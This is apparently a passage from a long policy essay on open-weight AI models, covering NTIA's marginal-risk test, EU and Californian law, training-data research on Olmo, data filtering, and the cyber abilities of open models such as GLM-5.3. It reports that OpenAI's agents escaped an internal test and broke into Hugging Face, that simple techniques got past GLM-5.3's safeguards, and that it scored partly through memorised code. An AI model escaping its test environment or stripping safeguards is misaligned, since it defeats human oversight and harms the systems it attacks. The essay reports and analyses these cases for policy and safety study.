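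The main idea in NTIA's reasoning came from the open side. NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk compared with closed models and other technology. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton had proposed this test in a February 2024 paper, and Stanford HAI's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024) urged the agency to use it. NTIA cites 17 comments in favour of the test, including those of CDT, Mozilla, OTI, Microsoft and Meta. Support was not limited to the open side. One of the 17 comments came from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which also thought that narrow export controls on models with worrying biological abilities might become justified.

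NTIA also took several points from the safety side. It wanted criteria for deciding which models should be tested before their weights became widely available, and it was prepared to make audits compulsory. It warned that an unsafe open model does not become acceptable just because equally unsafe systems already exist. It also acknowledged the main weakness of waiting for evidence: proof of a danger might arrive only after developers had released the models that posed it. To get earlier warning, it proposed monitoring the best closed models, since open ones would probably gain the same abilities months or years later. This approach gives less warning as the gap between closed and open models shrinks.

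MIRI's main concern, the loss of human control, had little effect. NTIA addressed it in a note, calling it "as-yet speculative" and saying that it could not usefully discuss it further. That was reasonable in 2024, when AI agents struggled with tasks such as booking a flight. It would be harder to defend after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although that incident involved a closed laboratory, not a public release.

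The written comments probably did not persuade NTIA to adopt the marginal test. Trivedi and Meysenburg quote a speech that Alan Davidson, who ran the agency, gave on 22 March 2024, five days before comments were due. He said the agency had "already learned" the importance of marginal risk. By then NTIA had held public events and met non-profit organisations, including OSI, in February. Those meetings and the academic paper are more likely sources of the test. The comments may have mattered more for showing the agency that companies, civil liberties groups and some biosecurity experts would all accept it.

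### The European exemption

The open side had already achieved some success in Europe. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version of the AI Act that exempted open-source components but not foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build. The next month GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, LAION and Open Future published a joint paper asking the law to make clear that sharing a component in a public repository does not count as putting a product on the market. They also asked for requirements for foundation models that were proportionate to the risk and took account of how open projects work, rather than a complete exemption.

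The final law, adopted in 2024, gave them much of this. It does not apply to free and open-source AI systems unless someone uses them for a purpose that the law bans, treats as high-risk or subjects to transparency rules. Developers of open general-purpose models do not have to write the technical documentation that others must prepare for regulators and companies building on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

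The exemption doesn't cover models that the EU considers a systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. By the rough estimates given earlier, Covenant-72B used a twentieth of that and Marin's planned run would use about a quarter, so the largest community projects fall below the threshold. Grok 4 used about fifty times the threshold. The developer of a model above it must test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents, whether or not the weights are published. The law therefore reduces paperwork for most open models but doesn't treat openness as a safeguard for the most powerful ones.

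European legislators also had to define "open", and they did so before OSI. Under their law, a model counts as open if its developer publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. These permissions come from the free software tradition. The law does not require developers to publish the training code, so a model can qualify in Europe and still fail OSI's test. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines are stricter about licences and exclude those that require some users to sign a separate commercial agreement. The licences for Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open would probably not qualify.

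It is hard to say how much the July 2023 paper contributed. Parliament had already accepted an exemption in principle, and the French company Mistral and the French government were lobbying against strict rules on general-purpose models for commercial reasons. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organization, had pressed for the law to cover such models in the first place. Each group got part of what it wanted in the final text.

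### California's SB 1047

The AI safety community helped write the first draft of SB 1047, which California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test these models and take reasonable care that they did not cause or enable a catastrophe, the duty that Lessig defended.

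The bill did not mention a ban on open weights, but supporters of openness had two serious objections. Early drafts required developers to be able to shut a model down, which is impossible once other people have copies. Developers might also be held responsible for what others did with altered versions. Wiener changed both provisions, limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and shifting responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a model. But removing a model's safeguards costs far less than $10 million, so the original developer would still have had to consider the possibility that someone would do this before releasing the weights.

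Companies also influenced the bill's text. Anthropic asked the legislature to drop a proposed new state agency and to limit lawsuits brought before any harm had occurred, and got much of what it asked for. It then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Meta and Google still opposed it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. He did not base the veto on openness. His first objection resembles the criticism of computing thresholds that both sides had made to NTIA, though MIRI would have corrected the threshold rather than dropped the rule.

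A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires the largest developers, open and closed alike, to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. It does not require them to prove that a model is safe before publishing its weights, so it avoids the question that made SB 1047 so divisive.

### Federal policy from 2025 to the December 2026 bills

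In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights, as the civil society letter had urged. The Trump administration cancelled the executive order that had prompted NTIA's study, then withdrew the whole export rule in May.

The new administration asked for comments of its own and received more than 10,000. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said the decision to release a model was "fundamentally up to the developer" and that the government should support open models. It assigned NTIA to encourage small businesses to adopt them, so the agency went from monitoring open weights for risks to promoting them. The plan also told government testers to examine advanced models for national security risks.

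The main reason for the change was competition with China. Withers had argued in 2024 that publishing weights helped America's rivals. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model, and officials began to worry that the rest of the world would build on Chinese technology. The Action Plan therefore valued American open models as a way to set international standards. This argument is about national influence and draws little on Stallman or OSI. It can justify restricting foreign models as easily as promoting American ones, and the administration considered doing both during the dispute over Kimi K3 in July 2026.

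Members of Congress have since proposed going much further than NTIA did. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Their effect on open weights would depend on when the regulator can act.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Its power to block a model would restrain an open-weight developer only if the regulator used it before release.
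- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. It comes closest to what MIRI asked for in 2024, and also to the licence before publication that CDT thought courts would be most likely to reject.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties. That liability could be a much greater burden for an open-weight developer, who cannot correct a fault in other people's copies.

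All three would leave stronger state laws in place. A developer could satisfy a federal regulator and still face a stricter rule in a state such as California, while anyone online could download what the developer released.

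## Does public inspection make models safer?

Supporters of open weights often assume that a model, like a program, becomes safer when anyone can inspect it. For software, this assumption rests on Linus's law, that bugs are easier to find when many people examine the code, and Kerckhoffs's principle, that a cryptographic system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

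*The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (Raymond, 1997) stated Linus's law, named after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The longer version is that if a program has enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly pin down almost any problem, and someone will find the fix obvious. This claim is about people who look at the code and can change it, and it does not cover whether users install the fix.

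The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. An army can replace a stolen key quickly, but replacing a whole system takes years. Cryptographers now usually publish their designs so that outsiders can look for weaknesses, though Kerckhoffs did not claim that publishing a design makes it stronger.

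By this standard, a closed model's weights are a poor key because they are very expensive to replace if someone steals them. An open-weight model has no key at all, so its safeguards have to work against someone who has the entire model. Trained refusals have not done this, as people have repeatedly removed them from open weights.

### The record of open-source software

In 2012 the maintainers of OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts much of the web's traffic, released a version with a flaw that let attackers read parts of a server's memory, including passwords. The code was public and hundreds of thousands of websites ran it, yet nobody reported the flaw, later called Heartbleed, for two years. Researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon then found it independently. OpenSSL had only a handful of maintainers at the time. Heartbleed does not strictly contradict Linus's law,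 which holds that bugs are easy to find when enough people look, because too few people were looking. But if every missed bug can be explained that way, the law is little help in predicting which programs are safe.

A back door in xz, a file compression tool, had a better outcome. In 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, investigated why logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long, and traced the delay to xz. Someone had hidden the back door there after spending two years winning the maintainer's trust. Distributors withdrew it before it reached most stable versions of Linux. Freund found the back door partly by luck, since he was not checking xz for flaws, but he could diagnose it because he could examine the software himself.

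Open Source Security's *given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow* (2026) argues that Linus's law never really held, and that open-source code was often good because programmers worried that somebody might look at it. That benefit would not require anyone to read the code. It is hard to see how it could apply to weights, which nobody writes by hand, but a developer that has to publish its training data has a similar reason to clean it.

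AI models can now review much of the open-source code that volunteers never read. Anthropic (2026), which publishes running totals, reports that its Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in such code by 2 November. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629 of those flaws, or about 12%. A critique by the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted only 217 fixes. It also found that the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

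Anthropic says the bottleneck is now people's capacity to check reports and to write and deploy fixes. Bad reports use up some of that capacity because each can take hours or days to evaluate, according to CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026). GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects in a pilot described in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026). Rushing fixes also carries risks. Hendrix and Faler report in *Bugmageddon?* (2026) that the number of publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 in November, more than double the total for 2025, and that hurried patches may have caused outages at several large organisations.

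Raymond expected the fix for a bug to be obvious once enough people were looking at the code. In 2026, searching code for flaws has become easy, but fixing them is still slow. Attackers can also read public fixes. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports the argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack before most users have updated. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi, a researcher, discusses fixes that maintainers made in a project's main code but never added to the released versions people use.

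### A flaw's life in code and in a model

The comparison between software and models works better at some stages of a flaw's life than at others.

| Stage | Flaw in code | Flaw in a model | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | People or AI agents read the code, test it or notice a failure | People notice bad answers or run tests, and can test more thoroughly if they have the weights | Mostly |
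| Diagnosis | A programmer traces the failure to particular lines | Researchers look for the training examples responsible | Sometimes, if the training data is public |
| Repair | A programmer rewrites the lines, often solving the problem completely | The developer trains the model further or retrains it, often with partial success | Partly |
| Distribution | Maintainers publish an update, which many devices install automatically | The developer publishes new weights, and users must download them and repeat their own fine-tuning | Partly |
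| Withdrawal | Most users want to abandon the old version because it endangers them | People who want the harmful behaviour keep the old weights | Only for flaws that hurt the user |

The most important difference is in users' reasons to update. A website owner whose server had the Heartbleed bug risked exposing customers' passwords, so they had a strong reason to install the fix. A company whose chatbot invents facts has a similar reason to switch to a better model, but someone who uses a model to plan attacks does not.

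The developer of a closed model can handle the last two stages easily by replacing the model on its own servers, which updates every customer at once. But outsiders can do much less to diagnose a closed model's flaws, because they see only its answers. Openness therefore helps most in the early stages of dealing with a flaw and makes the later stages harder.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's argument

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing research that is open to misuse helps defenders more than attackers. It followed the dispute over GPT-2, in which both OpenAI and its critics had borrowed their arguments from computer security.

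Publication helps attackers less if they could have found the knowledge anyway or cannot use it. It helps defenders only if a good defence exists and can spread at a reasonable cost. Software patches usually meet both conditions because they are quick to write and easy to distribute. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, one building at a time.

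Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse, like flaws in locks, would often be hard to patch, because many of the weaknesses it exploits are social. Criminals had already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no patch can stop people from recognising one another by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They expected publication to give the most help to people who could use the knowledge but could not have produced it. For weights, that means people who cannot afford to train a model. They did not weigh the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress, so their paper is not a complete case for secrecy.

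Supporters of public release had reasonable arguments. Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington had built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, so that others could learn to detect it. Zellers argued that malicious people could easily build their own model and that defenders needed to understand the attack. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, published a language model in full, arguing that researchers needed such tools to guard against misuse. The legal scholar Peter Swire had argued in 2004 that public code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret and knowing about them prompts programmers to fix them.

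Grover provides some evidence for both sides. It helped detect its own articles, as Zellers had hoped. But when the team used the detector to screen those articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. A forger with a copy of the detector could do the same screening.

Software is now harder to defend than Shevlane and Dafoe assumed, because maintainers cannot keep up with security reports. This makes software more like AI, but it does not strengthen the case for publication. Their argument remains strongest for biology. They pointed out that scientists still had no vaccine for HIV, so publishing how to make a dangerous virus may not lead to a defence against it.

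### What researchers learned from Olmo's training data

Because Ai2 publishes Olmo's training data and checkpoints, outsiders can try to trace a flaw to its cause. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes one attempt, by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. They found that a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 had begun to comply with certain harmful requests it had previously refused. The change came after preference training, a stage in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour one.

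Xiao and Aranguri looked for the pairs responsible in four steps:

1. They compared the answers from before and after preference training, and measured how the model's internal activity differed between them.
2. They measured the same kind of difference between the preferred and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 training pairs.
3. They ranked the pairs by how closely they matched the harmful change.
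4. They removed the top 30,000 and repeated the preference training.

Removing the pairs reduced harmful answers by 63%, without lowering scores on tests of mathematics or following instructions. Many of the pairs appeared to have the wrong answer marked as preferred. When Xiao and Aranguri swapped the labels instead, harmful answers fell by 78%, but mathematics scores dropped slightly. The dataset's answers came from 20 other models, and leaving out the four worst models reduced harmful answers by 84%. After setup, ranking the whole dataset cost about $30.

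Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* tried to find such problems before training. The researchers analysed about 260,000 answer pairs that Ai2 had used for Olmo 3 and predicted which behaviours they would strengthen or weaken. The predictions agreed closely with what models then learned (an R² of 0.9, where 1 is perfect). The researchers found that preference training weakened refusals, and they could correct this while keeping the general improvement in ability. They also found problems that few people would have tested for, such as inventing web links on sensitive topics and flattering people who asked nonsensical questions about physics. They could only partly correct these.

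Goodfire's researchers said they relied on the individual preferred and rejected answers, and on being able to change one part of the training and compare the result with Ai2's checkpoints (quoted in Ai2, 2026). Nobody could do this with Kimi K3, because its training data is private. Goodfire sells a product based on the method and Ai2 promotes full openness, so both have an interest in the result, but other researchers can check it because the data is public.

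Rosser and Lee had less success with Olmo 3 in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They chose seven behaviours, including using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument and telling upset users that their feelings are valid. They used several methods to score 25,000 training examples for their influence on each behaviour, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained a low-compute version of the model. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random. Refusal was the main exception. Even after they removed bold type from the training examples, the model used it as often as before.

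The scoring methods can be useful. When Rosser and Lee deliberately mixed harmful financial advice into harmless data, an AI judge identified 97% of the bad examples, and removing the examples it selected eliminated the resulting misbehaviour. They suspect that Olmo had learned many of the other habits earlier, as part of a general way of acting like an assistant. Some of a model's behaviours may not come from any small set of examples, whereas a programmer can usually find the lines that cause a bug.

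*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches trillions of tokens of training text for passages that match an Olmo model's answer word for word. The tool can show where a phrase appears in the data, but not whether that passage caused the answer.

Rosser and Lee did their work in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, so the safety community is already using what the open-source side publishes. Structured access could support the same kind of study, but only if a company shared its data and checkpoints and admitted trainees.

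### Filtering dangerous material from training data

If people can remove a model's refusals, it might be better for developers to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this idea. The team came mainly from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for severe risks. The project brought together open source and safety researchers, who both had a reason to solve the problem because an openly released model that stayed safe after people altered it would remove much of the conflict between them.

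The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on all the data. For others, the researchers first removed documents that might teach knowledge relevant to biological weapons. A program searched for suspicious terms and kept the over 91% of documents that had fewer than two. In the full version of the filter, a small language model then classified the rest, so that ordinary biology could stay in. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skipped the language model and removed every document the program had flagged, about 8% of the main training set.

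To avoid handling dangerous information, O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology. Always picking the longest of the four answers would get 46% right, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a harder format that never showed the model the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder format, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of other subjects.

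The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards, which developers add after the main training. When the team instead trained the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, the filtered models still lacked that knowledge, but the existing safeguards wore off, so a business could remove them by accident.

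The experiments have important limits:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example from a web search. A second safeguard helped with this, but nothing the team tried resisted a combination of further training and supplied documents.
- Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text, which a model can pick up from many kinds of data.
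- The models were small, had no training as chatbots and took tests on a harmless substitute for the real subject.
- Someone who can afford a little further training can usually afford more. O'Brien and colleagues hope that good training data will be harder to get than computing power. The harmless set they used, along with its test questions, cost its makers more than $200,000.

Later studies question and extend these results. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reanalysed the same models and concluded that filtering data does not by itself guarantee resistance to tampering. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training that suppressed a subject, using medicine as a harmless example. With both methods, a model with 1 billion parameters needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model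 as it did with filtering alone. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explores removing individual words or parts of words, because removing whole documents can discard a lot of useful text.

Filtering is closer to what Kerckhoffs had in mind than refusal training is. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and filtering code, and the protection does not depend on hiding either. But they withheld the dataset of text they had filtered out, as a precaution. A developer that published all its data, including everything it had removed, would give attackers a convenient collection of the material it did not want its model to learn. Even supporters of fully open data may therefore need an exception for what the filter removes.

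### Hugging Face's defence in July 2026

Some supporters of openness argue that defenders need open models whether or not public inspection makes models safer. Their best example comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026). AI agents had used a malicious dataset to run code on Hugging Face's servers, then stolen credentials and spread through several of its internal systems over a weekend. Five days later, according to PromptArmor's *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI took responsibility. Its agents had escaped from an internal test.

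Hugging Face detected the intrusion by using language models to sort through its security alerts. Its staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried leading closed models through the developers' services, but safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Zhipu AI, and ran it on their own machines. They reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days, and the analysis sent none of the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

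Willison called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, advising defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. It said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. OpenAI said the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, so safeguards like those that obstructed the investigation might also have stopped the attack.

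A closed model with fewer restrictions for trusted users could have solved part of the problem. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives cyber defenders this kind of access. A defender in such a programme need not worry as much about refusals, but would usually still have to send its logs to another company, and would need approval before an attack began. Large companies can arrange this more easily than small ones. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also asked for details of the attack to be available for the industry to study.

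This was a single incident, and Hugging Face has more chips and expertise than most victims. Still, it shows that a defender can need a model that nobody else can switch off or restrict. The staff had turned first to closed frontier models, but GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job. The episode is therefore a good reason to keep capable open models available, but a weaker reason to publish the weights of the most capable ones.

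## How much danger does releasing weights add?

Someone who wants to commit a crime with an open-weight model can often use something else instead, such as a search engine, ordinary hacking tools or a closed model. Marginal risk is the danger that a release adds to what these alternatives already make possible:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this subtraction into a six-step procedure, and NTIA adopted the test five months later. The paper is directly linked to the open source movement through its 25 authors, who included Stefano Maffulli, who then ran OSI, along with staff of EleutherAI, Hugging Face, GitHub and Meta and academics at Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere. The method comes from computer security, where analysts ask who might attack a system, how they would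 do it and what defenses already exist.

### One threat in six steps

The table applies the procedure to using AI to find software flaws. The last column gives the answers Kapoor and colleagues reached in February 2024.

| Step | What the analyst must establish | Finding flaws in software |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who might do what, and with which resources | Lone hackers, small groups or governments look for flaws they can exploit |
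| 2. Existing risk | How bad the problem is without open models | Attackers already have automated tools, and one good flaw may be enough for them |
| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Systems have several layers of protection, defenders run the same tools, and companies pay people who report flaws |
| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add | No known case of criminals succeeding this way with an open model |
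| 5. Ease of defence | How well society could respond to the added risk | Defenders can use models too, and know their own systems better |
| 6. Assumptions | What would change the answer | Defenders keep their lead in tools and pay to use them, and better models do not greatly favour attackers |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. They gave ChatGPT and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 code with a known flaw, and both models spotted it. Kapoor and colleagues also doubted that the developer of a closed model could reliably identify misuse, because an attacker looking for flaws asks much the same questions as a defender.

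They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but open image models let people with no special skill produce them, and users can fine-tune a model on one victim. There were already documented victims, the models could run on a phone, and nobody could recall a model once it was released. So the procedure doesn't always support release.

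Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that only one completed all six steps. That study, on computer-generated child sexual abuse material, measured how common the material was (less than 1% of what the forums it examined were sharing), traced most of it to the Stable Diffusion models and considered several defences. Two others, on voice-cloning scams and fake sexual images, had some evidence of marginal risk. The remaining four had none:

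- The phishing study did not examine whether emails written by a model would get past the filters in email services.
- The disinformation study showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but not that it persuades anyone. Distributing propaganda probably costs more than writing it.
- The cybersecurity analysis, by Seger and colleagues, did not compare open models with closed ones or with information already on the internet.
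- The biosecurity study did not compare a model's answers with what people could find online.

Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study may still be right. Gaps in a study therefore do not show that a release is safe.

They also admit that their procedure is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the risks against the benefits. It covers only dangers that people have already thought of, and they chose to leave out scenarios in which AI takes control from people, which were MIRI's main concern. Even people who favour some limits care about the benefits. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Elizabeth Seger now considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models.

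### Risk compared with what?

The answer to the subtraction depends heavily on what counts as the world without the release. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| What attackers can use | Successful attacks a year (invented) |
|---|---|
| Search engines and older tools | 100 |
| The same, plus closed models with safeguards | 110 |
| The same, plus last year's open-weight model | 125 |
| The same, plus a new open-weight model | 130 |

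The new model adds 30 attacks compared with older tools, 20 compared with a world with only closed models, and 5 compared with everything already available. A developer deciding whether to release this one model should use the 5, since that is the difference its decision makes. A government deciding whether to allow open weights at all should use the 20.

If a regulator judges each release only by how much it adds to the current risk, small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose there are 100 attacks a year, and ten developers release slightly better models one after another. Each model adds 5 attacks a year, which then count as part of the baseline for the next. After the tenth release there are 150 attacks a year. A regulator that allowed any increase of up to 5% would have approved all ten models, though it would have rejected a single model that added 50 attacks. It could instead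 keep the baseline at 100 and reject any release that took the total above 120. But it would then reject the fifth model, even though that model adds no more attacks than each of the four it approved.

Defenders of the marginal test have good replies. Attackers mostly want the best tool they can get, so ten equally capable models add little more danger than one. Defences also improve, which is why the procedure has a fifth step. If defences improved enough after each release to prevent 4 more attacks a year, the total after ten releases would be 110, not 150. Kapoor and colleagues also allow comparisons with other baselines, including hypothetical ones, so their method doesn't require a regulator to keep moving the baseline. But the reply about defences works only if they keep up, and that has to be measured.

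The baseline also includes what other developers release. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that if the United States banned open weights, people would use Chinese models instead, which he fears would be more dangerous. He wants the United States to develop safer open models and share the methods with China. His point about a ban by one country is sound, but developers can misuse the same reasoning. If five companies have equally dangerous models and each expects the others to publish, each can claim that its own release adds no danger, and all five may then publish.

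### Proof before or after release

Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to reduce the uncertainty first. Governments could then consider intervening if the marginal risk proved large enough, but would have to justify any rule that heavily burdened open developers. Many open source advocates take a similar view, partly because people have predicted disasters from open technology before, including from GPT-2, which turned out to be fairly harmless.

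Safety advocates reply that the most convincing evidence, a record of real attacks, can exist only after a model's release has made those attacks possible, as NTIA acknowledged. By then no one can recall the weights, while a company that wrongly holds back a model can still release it a year later.

Delay also has drawbacks, as Hugging Face's staff would have found in July if no capable open model had been available. A demand for proof of safety may also be impossible to meet, since MIRI itself says nobody knew how to provide it in 2024. While the evidence is weak, the side that has to prove its case will usually lose.

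Developers can partly assess the added danger before release by testing what a model can do. These tests show whether the model could help an attacker, but not how many more attacks will succeed.

### How far open models trail in cyber ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published such tests in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

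AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest needed only a technical background, while the hardest eight would normally need more than ten years of cybersecurity experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

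The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with a cheaper model, which might partly make up for its lower ability.

The simulated network had nobody defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup to maximize their performance. It also warned that open models might not soon repeat the large jump in ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

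Other estimates are similar. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 and well below the strongest American models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of cyber ability to estimate the lag of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. These groups used different tests, so the difference between four months and seven is weak evidence about whether the gap is growing. For general ability, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, whereas in 2024 MIRI put the lag at about two years.

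### GLM-5.3

Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had trained the model specifically to find software flaws. Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test that uses known flaws, which was higher than the scores of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Z.ai at first let only selected security partners use the model. After two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it published the weights under the MIT licence, an ordinary open-source licence. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying weights. Z.ai had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests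 and monitor its work. Those systems operate outside the model, so people who run their own copies can leave them out.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, which Anthropic published on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to trusted defenders in April because it could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. They judged that the release significantly increased the abilities available to malicious people, though they expected it to help defenders as well.

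The comparison with Mythos Preview matters more than the figures on safeguards, because anyone with the weights could have removed stronger safeguards too. But the comparison is less certain. If Epoch AI counted its lag of six to seven months back from GLM-5.3's release in August, its index puts the model level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared.

Anthropic sells a competing closed model, so readers had reason to be suspicious. *a year to fix security*, a developer's post on jyn.dev, noted this financial motive but agreed with the company. Nvidia's Jensen Huang continued to call for more American open models. Many experts consulted by MIT Technology Review preferred staged release, which Z.ai had tried for two weeks.

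*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes outside tests by the security company Irregular, which found the model capable but unreliable. Irregular gave GLM-5.3 13 realistic attack scenarios. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate test, the model had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. Its memory of the original code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined, so scores on such tests may exaggerate how well a model would find flaws in code it has never seen. Irregular had noticed the same problem with closed models.

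*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports a more worrying result from a controlled experiment at Epoch AI. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser, using about $1,000 of computing power. The model exploited the delay between when a security fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. A Russian news report, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), says that Mozilla closed the hole on 27 October after the researchers warned it, and that a similar attempt on Google's Chrome failed despite costing about $100,000. The experiment shows what the model can do with one popular program, but the marginal risk of releasing it also depends on whether criminals could have got a closed model to do the same work.

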